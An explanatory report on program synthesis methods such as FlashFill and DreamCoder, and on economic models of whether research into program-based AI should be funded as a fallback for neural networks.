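# Keeping program-based AI research alive as a fallback for neural networks

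## Program synthesis and the idea of holding it in reserve

Nearly all advanced AI systems in 2026 are large neural networks. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, often billions of them, which developers adjust during training until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Much recent progress has come from scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models. A far smaller group of researchers works on program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification or fit given examples. Some of them want to build what this report calls program-based AI, whose learned knowledge sits mainly in explicit programs that a person can read, test and edit.

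One proposal is to keep funding program synthesis so that it stays usable as a fallback if neural networks fail or are withdrawn. To judge this proposal, readers need to know how program synthesis works, how much of it depends on neural networks, and what would lead people to switch to it.

### What a program synthesizer does

*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) defines the task as automatically finding a program that does what a user wants, expressed as constraints of some kind. In the early decades, the constraint was a complete logical specification. A theorem prover constructed a proof that the specification could be met, and the system extracted a program from that proof. Writing the specification was often as hard as writing the program, so researchers moved towards weaker kinds of instruction, above all examples. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama,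 2018) calls this inductive synthesis, in which the system must generate a function that matches a given set of inputs and outputs.

Suppose a spreadsheet has a column of full names, and the user wants each written as a surname followed by an initial. The user types one example, "John Smith" → "Smith, J." The synthesizer has a few building blocks: take the first word, take the last word, take the first letter, insert fixed text, and join pieces together. It tries combinations of these on "John Smith" and discards any that give the wrong output, such as "take the last word", which gives only "Smith". It keeps a program that joins the last word, a comma and a space, the first letter of the first word, and a full stop, because this gives "Smith, J." The same program turns "Grace Hopper" into "Hopper, G.", as the user wanted.

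Other programs also pass. One prints "Smith, J." whatever the input. Another puts "J." after every surname and would turn Grace Hopper into "Hopper, J." FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that does this job, may have millions of programs that fit this single example, according to Gulwani and colleagues, and most of them don't do what the user wants. A second example rules out the two programs above. Matching the examples is therefore evidence that a program is right, and more examples strengthen that evidence, but they don't prove it.

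Synthesizers can also find programs that people struggle to write. *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* (Fitzgerald, 2020) gives the example of isolating the rightmost zero in a string of binary digits with only three machine instructions. For the input 011010011, the answer is 000000100, where the one marks the position of that zero. The solution flips every digit of the input, separately adds one to the input, and keeps only the ones that the two results share. Fitzgerald's synthesizer finds a working program in under a second and the shortest one in about a minute.

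### Why the search explodes

Three instructions is a very short program, and longer programs are much harder to find because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with length. This is the central difficulty. With 20 building blocks, there are 20 choices at each step, so there are 20^10, or about 10 trillion, programs of length 10. A machine that tests a million programs a second would need roughly four months to try them all, and six and a half years to try those of length 11. Real programs branch and take arguments, so the true count differs, but it also grows exponentially.

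Gulwani and colleagues report in their survey that one of the best systems of the time for finding shorter versions of existing code could explore a space of 10^79 programs by discarding huge numbers of candidates at once. Finding an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard function that condenses a file into a short fingerprint, would have required exploring a space of 10^5943 programs.

The traditional remedy is a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of problem and so limit what the system must search. FlashFill's language is for manipulating text, so it can express many edits to names, dates and addresses, but not programs that draw pictures or steer robots. The designer must make the language large enough to include the right answer but small enough to search. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* lists striking this balance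 as one of the field's two main open difficulties, along with the scale of the search itself.

For a long time, an expert had to redo this design work for each domain, and often had to design the search procedure as well. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) blame those two requirements for the limited use of program synthesis across AI, and they built *DreamCoder* to try to remove both.

### Library learning and DreamCoder

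Library learning means finding code fragments that recur in solved problems and saving them as new building blocks. If a system with the 20 blocks from before learns five more, and those five shorten the solution of a new problem from ten steps to four, it has 25^4 = 390,625 candidates to search instead of 10 trillion. The same machine can search them in less than half a second instead of four months.

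The search shrinks only if the learned blocks suit the new problem. If the solution still takes ten steps, the larger vocabulary expands the search to 25^10, or about 95 trillion possibilities, nine times the original number. Ellis and colleagues express the size of the search as breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. A library reduces depth but increases breadth. To bring breadth back down, DreamCoder uses a small neural network that estimates which blocks a problem is likely to need.

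DreamCoder, which its developers released in 2020, ran through a repeating cycle of three phases:

1. **Solving.** The system took a batch of problems and searched for programs that solved them, trying first the candidates that the neural network rated most likely. It kept up to five solutions for each problem.
2. **Compressing.** It looked for fragments that the solutions had in common and added the most useful ones to the library.
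3. **Training the guide.** It trained the network on its own past solutions and on "dreams", which are practice problems that it made up by assembling random programs from the library. The dreams mattered because the system typically had only 100 to 200 real problems, too few to train a network.

The compressing phase needs a rule for what deserves a place in the library. DreamCoder chose the library L that made this total as small as possible:

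length of L + the sum, over all solved problems, of the length of each solution when rewritten with L

Length here means the negative logarithm of a probability, but counting symbols conveys the idea. A fragment of six symbols that appears in four solutions takes up 24 symbols. If it is saved once in the library and called four times, it takes up ten. Saving a fragment that appears only once doesn't reduce the total, so it is left out of the library.

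The way programs are written often hides the fragments they share. DreamCoder extracted "map", a standard tool that applies any operation to each item of a list, from one program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number. It had to rewrite both programs to find the common part, and there were about 10^14 ways to do so. Much of the technical contribution was a data structure that could represent all those rewritings with about a million nodes, in a few minutes of computation.

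Over successive cycles, DreamCoder built new blocks from earlier ones. In the list-processing experiments, it learned to filter a list, used the filter to find the largest element, used that to find the nth largest, and finally sorted lists by asking for the largest, the second largest and so on. The sorting program needed five function calls with the learned library, and the search found it in under ten minutes. The same program needed 32 calls in the starting vocabulary, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

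DreamCoder also improved on a public benchmark of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 synthesis competition. It solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after, with ten minutes for each problem. The best competition entry had solved 82.4%, but with an hour per problem and a separate hand-built set of blocks for each one. Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors, a modest amount even then. In a harder experiment, the system started with a handful of primitives from the 1959 language Lisp and had to work out the basics of list programming by itself, which took about a year of total processor time.

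Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that these problems all had crisp solutions. They named noisy, uncertain data as a key challenge, and thought that common sense and natural language would require "much more innovation". Work on the method has continued, and Chaudhuri reports that Stitch, a successor to the compressing phase, runs several orders of magnitude faster.

More recent systems use a large language model, a neural network that generates text and code, for this job. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026), which models how people form reusable concepts, a language model writes Python programs to reproduce visual patterns and keeps its helper functions for later use, with no explicit compression rule. TheoryCoder-2, in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), uses a language model to write the abstract actions that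 a planner works with, such as "eat", which requires that the food is not yet eaten. People wrote those definitions by hand for the earlier version. They still supply a few toy examples because, without these, current language models tend to produce abstractions that are too fine or too coarse.

### Three versions of the fallback

Program synthesis includes both systems that use a language model to write programs and systems that use no neural network. The two kinds differ greatly as fallbacks for neural networks, because the first still depends on one.

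**Pure search** uses no neural network. The system enumerates programs, or translates the problem into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. FlashFill and Fitzgerald's synthesizer both work this way, as did the winner of the first contest on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2020. Each ARC puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the task is to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Knoop and Chollet (2024) put the winning score at 19% in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. According to Chaudhuri, the weakness of pure search is that logic can rule out programs that cannot work but gives little help in choosing among the rest.

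**Neural-guided search**, used in DreamCoder, adds a network that ranks the choices, while a conventional search procedure still assembles and tests the program. Knoop and Chollet compare this to chess, where a player calculates only the few moves that intuition suggests. The network can be small, but it still matters. Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder without its network, without its library learning, and against several older methods. In the drawing and tower-building tasks, none of these alternatives solved more than 60% of the test problems, while the full system solved nearly all of them.

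With **model-written programs**, a language model writes the code and ordinary software runs it to see whether it works. Knoop and Chollet describe an ARC entry by Ryan Greenblatt that had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checked each one against the examples, scoring 43%. Newer entries feed the errors back to the model and ask for a better attempt, a process that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls a refinement loop. The finished program is explicit, but the skill that produced it remains in the weights of a very large network. Under a strict definition of "program-based AI", such a system qualifies only in part, to the extent that it keeps its knowledge in a library of code.

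The usual alternative to all of these is a network that answers directly, with no program in between. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on ARC in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They trained two copies of the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on the same synthetic puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program that explained the examples (induction), and the other learned to output the answer grid directly (transduction).

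The two copies had similar success rates but solved mostly different puzzles. This pattern held when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. Programs did better on exact calculation and on combining several concepts, while direct answers did better on fuzzier perception. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes the same split among contest entries.

The system can check a program by running it on the examples, and discards it if it fails. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, about 9% of the programs that passed this check still gave a wrong answer on the test grid, which is the "Hopper, J." problem again. A direct answer can't be checked this way, but the network always produces one, whereas a search for programs may find none that fits. Li and colleagues therefore combined the two, trying programs first and using the direct answer when no program fitted.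 In their system the neural network's direct answer is the fallback, the opposite of the arrangement discussed here.

| Approach | What produces the result | What remains to inspect | Neural network needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure search | Enumeration or a logic solver | A program | None |
| Neural-guided search | Search, with a network ranking the choices | A program, and often a readable library | Can be small |
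| Model-written programs | A language model, with software testing its code | A program | A large one |
| Direct answer | A neural network | The answer and the network's weights | Usually a large one |

A network's errors also have different effects in each case. In neural-guided search, a network that guides poorly mostly just slows the search, because the search procedure tests every candidate program before accepting it. When a language model writes the programs, the same test catches many of the bad ones. When a network answers directly, its mistakes go straight into the answer.

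### The proposal and its three triggers

The proposal is to pay a modest number of researchers to keep working on program-based AI, whether or not it can currently compete with neural networks. This would keep skilled people, working code and good test problems available for when someone needs them.

Few authors have argued specifically for holding program synthesis in reserve. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) come closest in *A narrowing of AI research?*, a study of the variety of topics in AI papers. They value variety partly because a field with no alternatives has nothing to switch to if its dominant technology turns out to have an unexpected defect. Their example is the combustion engine, which society came to rely on before it recognised the effects of carbon dioxide. They were writing about AI methods in general, so applying their argument to program synthesis is an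 inference, and it assumes that program synthesis would be a usable alternative.

Other authors make the bolder claim that neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs, are a better way to do AI now. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the view that scaling is all AI needs and call these combinations the most promising path to systems that reason robustly. Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, object to a "monolithic perspective" in the field and present neurosymbolic work as a source of variety in methods. The case for a reserve requires only some chance that neural networks will run into trouble that program-based systems would escape, so a person could disagree with Belle and Marcus about the most promising path and still want a reserve.

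Three kinds of event, or triggers, might create the demand.

A *scaling stall* would occur if increasing computing power, data and model size no longer brought improvements worth the cost. Existing networks would still work, and researchers could use them to guide a search or write programs, so all three versions of the fallback would be available. The fallback would help only if at least one version could make progress where larger networks could not.

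A *transparency rule* would require developers to show how a system reaches its results, perhaps only in fields such as medicine or lending. If the rule covered only the system that makes the decision, it might allow a readable program whatever its origin, but if it also covered the tools used in development, it could exclude a program written by a language model.

A *crisis*, such as a serious accident or a loss of control over an AI system, might lead governments or companies to withdraw large neural networks. These models could then no longer write new programs, but the programs they had already written would still run. Pure search would be unaffected. Neural-guided search could continue as before if the authorities still allowed small networks, and would work less well if they did not.

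So the version best suited to use after a stall may be unusable after a crisis, which means a funder who wants a fallback for all three triggers cannot just fund the version that performs best today.

### The reserve as an option

Economists call this kind of arrangement an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. For example, a company might pay a landowner every year for the right to buy a field at an agreed price within the next ten years. If the company's business grows, it buys the field and builds. If not, it loses only the yearly payments. The right can be worth paying for even when the company will probably never build. Its value, apart from that of any present use of the field, is called option value.

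The yearly payment is the *holding cost*. For program-based AI, it would cover salaries, students, some computing and the work of keeping old software running on new machines. This cost probably differs a good deal between versions of program-based AI. Companies already pay for language models that write code, for commercial reasons, while fewer of them fund pure search.

The agreed price of the field corresponds to the *cost of use*. After a trigger, someone would still have to expand the teams, build domain-specific languages for new areas and adapt the methods to messy data. DreamCoder needed only about a day of training in most of its domains, but nobody knows what a system broad enough for commercial use would require. If the cost of use is very high, the holder may decline to use the option even after the trigger.

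The ten-year limit is the *expiry*. No contract sets such a date for a line of research. The reserve could lose its value gradually, as practitioners retire and take their tacit knowledge (skills they never wrote down) with them, or quickly, for instance if neural systems became able to reconstruct the whole field on request before any trigger arrived. Funders pay year by year, so they can reconsider each year whether to continue.

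The comparison with the field is imperfect because a society that lets program synthesis lapse keeps the published papers and can hire people to start again, whereas a company that lets its option lapse may find that someone else has built on the land. Continuous funding therefore provides a head start, which is the time saved after a trigger because research had not stopped. The value of the reserve depends on how likely a trigger is, how long the head start would be, and how much the saved time would matter.

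## The case for funding the research continuously

Supporters of continuous funding argue that companies and researchers gain most from improving the technology people use now, so few of them will maintain an alternative that people might want in ten years, even if everyone would be better off having it. They expect program-based AI research to dwindle unless someone deliberately funds it, and to be at its weakest when the fallback is needed.

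Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, turned this idea into an economic model. His main example was vehicle research, nearly all of which went into petrol engines until the first decade of this century, although many people expected a large market for other energy sources. He warned that even if more research on electric cars looks worthwhile in hindsight, it may not have been a reasonable investment at the time. To judge that, he modelled what a researcher and a society could each expect to gain.

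### Why self-interest neglects the alternative

The simplest version of the model has two periods and two technologies. Buyers use only the active technology in the first period. In the second, with probability p, they abandon it and switch to the alternative. Acemoglu was not writing about AI, but in this report the active technology is neural networks, the alternative is program-based AI, and the switch happens after a trigger.

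A researcher has one unit of time and spends x of it on the active technology and 1 − x on the alternative. Time t spent on a technology improves it with probability h(t), which rises more slowly as t increases. An improvement raises quality from 1 to 1 + λ, and the researcher's income from it equals that quality. Before the second period's sales, other people improve on the researcher's result with probability v. If they do, they take those sales and the researcher gets nothing, because in the model, as under much of real patent law, inventors can build on earlier work without paying for it.

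A successful improvement to the active technology earns 1 + λ immediately. It earns the same again in the second period if buyers don't switch and no rival overtakes it. A successful improvement to the alternative earns nothing in the first period, and earns 1 + λ in the second only if buyers do switch and no rival overtakes it. The researcher's expected income is therefore:

h(x)(1 + λ)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] + h(1 − x)(1 + λ)p(1 − v)

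The best division of time is the one at which a little more time would bring in the same income from either technology. If h′ is the extra chance of success from that little more time, and 1 + λ cancels from both sides, the condition is:

h′(x)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x)p(1 − v)

Economists compare this with the choice of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains. The planner also values what rivals do with the researcher's result. A rival's improvement takes quality to (1 + λ)², and in the model it could not have happened without the original one. The planner's condition is:

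h′(x)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v) + (1 − p)v(1 + λ)] = h′(1 − x)[p(1 − v) + pv(1 + λ)]

Both brackets are larger than before, but the alternative's has grown proportionally more. Some of the active technology's income comes in the first period, before any rival can interfere, while all of the alternative's income comes later, when a rival may already have taken it. So the researcher, who ignores what rivals gain, undervalues work on the alternative more than work on the active technology.

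### How much research the model recommends

Acemoglu gives no numbers for this example, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose h(t) = √t, so a quarter of the researcher's time gives a 50% chance of success and all of it guarantees success. In either condition, let A be the bracket on the active side and B the bracket on the alternative's side. The alternative's share of research time is then B²/(A² + B²).

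If λ = 0.5, v = 0.5 and the chance of a switch is 20%, the researcher has A = 1.4 and B = 0.1, so the alternative gets 0.5% of the time. The planner has A = 2 and B = 0.25, so the alternative gets 1.5%.

| Chance of a switch (p) | Chance that rivals improve the result (v) | Researcher's share for the alternative | Planner's share for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.03% | 0.08% |
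| 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.8% | 12.9% |

In every row the researcher works too little on the alternative, and the gap between the researcher's choice and the planner's is widest where rivals move fast. When v rises from 50% to 90%, the researcher almost gives up on the alternative, since somebody else will probably own the best version by the time it sells. The planner gives the alternative a slightly larger share, because fast followers make an early start more valuable to society.

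The planner's share is also small in most rows. Even if a switch is as likely as not, about seven-eighths of the effort should go to the technology already in use. A supporter of the reserve can therefore agree that neural networks should get nearly all the money and still think program-based AI gets too little. In a field of 100,000 researchers, 1.5% would be 1,500 people.

In this example, correcting the researcher's division of time to match the planner's raises the expected value of the research by only about 0.14% when the chance of a switch is 20%, and by about 1.5% when it is 50%. That could still be a lot of money in an industry as large as AI, but the model doesn't imply that neglecting the alternative is ruinous.

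These figures depend heavily on the choice of √t. If returns diminish faster, so that a small team achieves much of what a large one could, the alternative deserves a larger share. With the fourth root instead of the square root, a 20% chance of a switch and v = 0.5, the researcher's share is 2.9% and the planner's is 5.9%. To use the model, a funder would need to know how much a small program synthesis community can achieve compared with a large one, and no one has measured that.

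Acemoglu also built a fuller model, in which time runs continuously and many researchers compete over many products. It gives an even starker result, with nobody working on alternatives at all in the equilibrium he describes. But in this model, the claim that society would do better with more variety requires that switches between technologies happen often enough. If switches are very rare, concentrating on the active technology may be right.

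Acemoglu suggests that differences among researchers provide a partial remedy. Some people work on the neglected technology anyway because they are better suited to it, more optimistic about it, or less concerned about money. François Chollet's work on program synthesis is a current example, as is the work of Joshua Tenenbaum, one of DreamCoder's developers. Klinger and colleagues open their study of AI research with an interview in which Tenenbaum compares his field to backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, which for decades was "cool math" with little to show for it. He hoped his own work might eventually succeed in the same way, though that could take another couple of decades. Acemoglu thinks such people benefit everyone else, but he doesn't expect them to close the whole gap.

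### Kortum's version, and the problem of critical mass

Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, simplified the continuous model and got a much more extreme recommendation. He assumed that innovation comes more easily in the alternative, since fewer people have picked over its ideas. Let z be how many times easier it is, a the yearly rate at which alternatives replace mainstream technologies, r the rate at which people discount future income, and n the rate of innovation if everyone worked on the mainstream. When the result is positive, the market puts this share of research into the alternative:

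((z − 1)a − r) / (zn)

For example, suppose innovation is twice as easy in the alternative, the yearly switching rate is 10%, the discount rate is 5%, and a fully staffed mainstream would improve each product once every two years on average. The market's share for the alternative is then 5%.

The planner puts all research effort into the alternative. An innovation there becomes useful only after the switch, so its present value is a/(r + a), or two-thirds, of a mainstream innovation's. But the same effort produces twice as many innovations in the alternative, so an hour of research on it is worth 4/3 as much as an hour on the mainstream, however many hours have already gone into the alternative. If innovation in the alternative were only 1.4 times as easy, the ratio would fall to 0.93 and the planner would put nothing into it.

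The planner's answer jumps from nothing to everything because Kortum leaves out the diminishing returns that Acemoglu's two-period example includes. Both economists conclude that a market can underfund the alternative, but they disagree completely about how much it should get. A supporter of the reserve can cite both to argue that it may be underfunded, but neither gives a reliable figure for its budget.

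Kortum also doubted that Acemoglu had found the real obstacle. In Acemoglu's model, more people working on a technology makes each result less profitable, because a rival will soon surpass it. Kortum thought the opposite might be true of neglected fields. His example was electric cars, which were poor because batteries were poor. Better batteries needed a large group of talented people who could learn from one another. The field lacked that critical mass, so more competitors would have helped it. He called this argument "quite speculative" and offered no evidence beyond the example.

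If he is right about critical mass, a cheap reserve funded below the threshold would produce almost nothing, and a funder might do better to support one strong group than to spread the same money over ten weak ones. In Acemoglu's example, by contrast, even a very small effort is worthwhile, since the first hours are the most productive. Klinger and colleagues propose that future studies look for a "minimum viable threshold" below which a research topic can't sustain itself, but they don't estimate one for any part of AI.

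### How well the assumptions fit AI research

The assumption that others can build freely on a result fits AI well. Researchers publish papers and release code, and people who extend the work pay them nothing. New methods also replace old ones quickly, which corresponds to a high v, where the gap between the researcher's choice and the planner's is widest. Academics are partly protected from this, because later researchers cite the work they improve on. But those citations depend on people continuing to work in the field, so a scientist who moves into a shrinking field can expect fewer of them.

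The assumption that buyers have no use for the old technology after a switch fits best when the trigger is a crisis in which governments withdraw large neural networks. If scaling stalled, the existing networks would still be in use, and a transparency rule might exclude them from only some markets. In these milder cases, the alternative would gain less from the switch than it does in the model, so it deserves a smaller share.

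In the two-period example, both technologies also start with the same quality, and p doesn't depend on how good the alternative is. Neither is true of program-based AI. It starts far behind neural networks on most tasks, and people will turn to it after a stall, a rule or a crisis only if it works. So p has to be the probability both that one of these events happens and that people then adopt program-based AI.

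That second condition matters because program-based AI isn't the only candidate. Suppose the 20% chance of a switch is spread equally over six alternatives, a number that AI researchers have proposed. Extending the square-root example to six gives each of them about 0.04% of the research effort, and all six together about 0.26%, compared with 1.5% when there was only one. Here, uncertainty about which alternative will win reduces the best total, although people often give it as a reason to fund many of them. If returns diminish faster, as with the fourth root, the reduction is proportionally smaller, from 5.9% to about 3.3%.

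Correcting other omissions in the models would strengthen the case for the reserve. In the two-period example, a technology that nobody works on keeps its original quality. In the fuller model, it can even improve without any work, because it never falls more than a fixed distance behind the active technology. This is partly true of program synthesis, which has benefited from faster computers and better language models without any effort of its own. But experienced people retire, software stops running, and students learn other things. If a neglected field decays, a funder must spend something just to keep it where it is, and the models leave out the benefit of doing so.

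The models also give an improvement the same value whenever it comes. A working alternative during a crisis, when hospitals or power companies have lost systems they rely on, might be worth far more than one step of quality in an ordinary year. The models are least informative about such cases, which matter most to supporters of the reserve.

The incentive problem applies mainly to pure search and to search guided by small networks, since companies already pay for model-written programs. Those two methods are also the ones that would be needed in a crisis, so the argument from incentives is strongest for them.

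### Lock-in to a dominant technology

A related worry is lock-in, where a technology becomes hard to leave because so much else depends on it. Acemoglu treats the literature on lock-in as closely related to his own model, though the mechanism differs. In his model, researchers neglect the alternative because others will capture the reward. With lock-in, each person who adopts a technology makes it more attractive to the next person, so an early lead can grow even if the leading technology isn't the better design.

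Klinger and colleagues give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which suited early mechanical typewriters, whose keys could jam, and survived into the computer age because so many people had learned to type on it. They also cite nuclear power, which early military demand steered towards the light-water reactor, a design less suited to civilian use. In AI, they point to Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because the right machines happen to exist. Many of the ideas behind today's neural networks date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they became practical at scale only in the 2010s, helped by graphics chips developed for video games. Their success then attracted money for more data, better chips and more trained people, which made neural networks even more attractive.

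Lock-in mainly makes the reserve harder to use. After a trigger, an organisation that wanted to replace its neural networks would still have staff, software, data and tests suited to them. Some of the barriers may be lower for program synthesis than for other alternatives. DreamCoder ran on ordinary processors, so nobody would have to invent a new chip first. But there would be a shortage of people who know how to design languages and searches, and of tools that outsiders can use. This suggests that a reserve of only papers and prototypes would give a shorter head start than one that also included trained engineers and usable, maintained software.

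Lock-in is hard to prove, because neural networks would also attract heavy investment if they were simply the better technology. *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay published by the OECD, acknowledges that concentrating on a dominant design might make research more efficient by keeping people out of dead ends.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

If the argument from incentives is right, research should cluster around the dominant technology. Klinger and colleagues were among the first to look for this in a large body of AI papers. Their data end in August 2020, before the boom in large language models, so their work is now a historical baseline.

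The researchers collected 1.84 million papers from a public repository where scientists post work before publication. To find the ones about AI, they started with four subject categories that were clearly about AI, identified the words typical of those categories, and added papers from other fields that used them unusually often. This produced about 110,000 AI papers. They then used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to sort the contents of the abstracts into 750 topics. They discarded 193 topics as too generic or too hard to interpret.

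They measured variety in three ways:

- **Balance** asks how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so that a higher total means less variety. Ten topics with 10% each give 0.1, while one topic with 91% and nine with 1% each give 0.83.
- **Weitzman diversity** adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how popular they are. A topic with a handful of papers counts as much as one with thousands.
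- **Rao-Stirling diversity** combines the two. It is high when papers are spread evenly over topics that differ greatly.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) spread to new problems. From about 2017 they levelled off, and some versions of these measures fell slightly. At about the same time, the combined share of the most popular topics, which had been shrinking, began to grow again. Klinger and colleagues later repeated the analysis with a different way of selecting papers, a different topic model and equal numbers of papers from each year, and still found the levelling off. The results for Weitzman diversity were less consistent.

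The choice of measure matters for a reserve because balance falls whenever the leading topic grows faster than the rest, even if nobody leaves the smaller ones. If program synthesis kept all its researchers while AI research grew tenfold, its share would fall by 90%. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing community. Weitzman diversity is better suited to assessing a fallback because it reflects whether unusual lines of work still exist, but it doesn't distinguish a healthy small field from one that is nearly dead.

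They also compared companies with universities. Companies accounted for about 10% of participation in AI papers, ten times their share in the rest of the repository. The researchers drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each side so that the greater volume of university work wouldn't distort the comparison. Company research was narrower on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, and the hardware and software for running large networks, and did relatively less work on health, ethics and symbolic methods. Symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic and include program synthesis, were also a falling share of AI research as a whole.

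MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had narrow research profiles for their size, closer to those of Google and Microsoft, while smaller universities, many of them outside the United States, tended to have more varied ones. The estimates for individual institutions were very uncertain. If the pattern holds, a funder who wants to preserve neglected methods might find them outside the most prestigious laboratories.

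One result changed between versions of the study. Klinger and colleagues first reported, from 118 organisations, that variety within organisations was mostly declining. In the revised analysis of 188, it was generally rising. Most of the yearly trends in both versions were too weak to distinguish from chance, so this part of the evidence is unreliable. The field can still narrow if organisations all broaden into the same topics.

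The revised version also reports that papers with a company author had received about 26 citations on average, against about 14 for the others. A gap of roughly two to one remained after the researchers allowed for topic, year and the size of the collaboration. This fits the idea that companies draw others towards their own interests but doesn't establish it, because companies may simply do work that other researchers find more useful.

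More recent studies show further concentration. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 440,000 computer science papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much the vocabularies of random pairs of papers from each year differed. The average difference in computer science fell at a nearly constant rate over the decade, slowing slightly after 2021, while it barely changed in physics and mathematics. After examining the most common terms, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues attributed the fall to computer scientists concentrating on areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

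This doesn't contradict the rise in variety that Klinger and colleagues saw in AI before 2017. AI can become more varied while computer science as a whole becomes less so, because AI makes up a growing share of it. Some of the measured fall could also come from changes in how papers are written. In the health and life sciences, most of an apparent decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases. They published no such correction for computer science, where papers were also becoming more uniform, with the share that followed a standard five-part outline rising from 25% to 55%.

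Counts of topics at AI conferences support the same conclusion. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), large language models overtook reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the leading topic during 2024 and accounted for about 1,296 papers in 2025. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the number of papers on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences, reports that some fast-moving areas consolidated while work expanded on agents and on systems that handle images and sound as well as text.

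So AI research has concentrated on one family of methods, as the model predicts, but it would also have done so if that family had simply proved best. None of these studies tracks how many people work on program synthesis, which is the figure a funder of the fallback research most needs.

### The argument for a portfolio

Many AI researchers who want more variety argue from the history of their field rather than from economic models. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) do so in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, written for the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers in the United States. They observe that AI has passed through several dominant approaches since 1956, including symbolic processing, hand-built stores of expert knowledge, and statistical learning. Each looked like the final answer while it lasted. They expect neural networks to give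 way in turn and call an eventual shift "virtually inevitable", though they don't say when it will come or what will replace neural networks.

Governments paid for decades of academic work on neural networks, language models and computer vision before any of it was commercially important. According to Jensen and colleagues, funders didn't foresee this outcome, but supported a range of approaches because they knew they couldn't tell which would succeed. Companies, under pressure to ship products, tend to extend what already works. Jensen and colleagues therefore want governments to keep paying for alternatives, and to resist the impression that "AI is done, except for the scaling".

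They describe six candidates:

- neurosymbolic AI
- neuromorphic AI, which uses chips built to behave like nerve cells
- embodied AI, which learns through a physical body
- multi-agent AI, in which several specialised systems work together
- human-centred AI, designed from the start to collaborate with people
- quantum AI

They chose approaches that were "possible, but not necessarily likely", so listing an approach was not a prediction that it would succeed. Program synthesis isn't named among the six. Neurosymbolic AI includes some of it, but not pure search, which has no neural component.

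The history gives limited support for a portfolio, because it shows one neglected approach becoming dominant but includes little about the money spent on approaches that never did. A proper test would count both the successes and the failures. The list also shows that the mainstream can absorb an alternative without reserve funding. Jensen and colleagues contrast multi-agent AI with single large models, but teams of agents built on language models are now common, and commercial developers pay for much of the work.

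They do identify a benefit that doesn't depend on a trigger. Many of the techniques that now make neural networks more efficient were adapted from earlier approaches to AI. If program synthesis keeps supplying such ideas, their value offsets part of its funding, so holding it in reserve costs less than its budget. Klinger and colleagues make a similar point with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining neural networks with a much older method of searching through possible moves.

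Velasquez and colleagues give more specific evidence of present benefits. They describe an off-road driving system that combined small neural networks with equations from physics. It predicted a vehicle's motion as well as the best existing method while using 1% of the training data and 96.9% fewer parameters. Another system, which used explicit knowledge to recognise new kinds of object from a few examples, was about 95% smaller than the best purely neural one and slightly more accurate. They think large models and symbolic knowledge complement each other, and that relying too much on either is a mistake.

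These are good reasons to vary methods, but they support program-based AI only indirectly. People supplied the physics equations in the driving system, so it did not have to discover them by searching for a program. Every system that Velasquez and colleagues recommend keeps a neural network at its core. Their research would help if scaling stalled, but much less if neural networks of every size became unavailable.

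Belle and Marcus list weaknesses that they think larger neural networks won't cure. Neural networks need a lot of data, have difficulty incorporating expert knowledge, can produce outputs that break known rules, and perform poorly in conditions unlike those they trained on. The reasoning tests they cite used models from 2025 and earlier, and neural systems have improved greatly since, particularly in mathematics, so that part of their case is now weaker. Their points about guarantees and inspection depend less on how capable the models are. Belle and Marcus also think the experience of robotics suggests that the neurosymbolic field should not settle on a single framework. They call the neurosymbolic approach probably necessary for progress but not sufficient, and warn against treating it as a "magic bullet".

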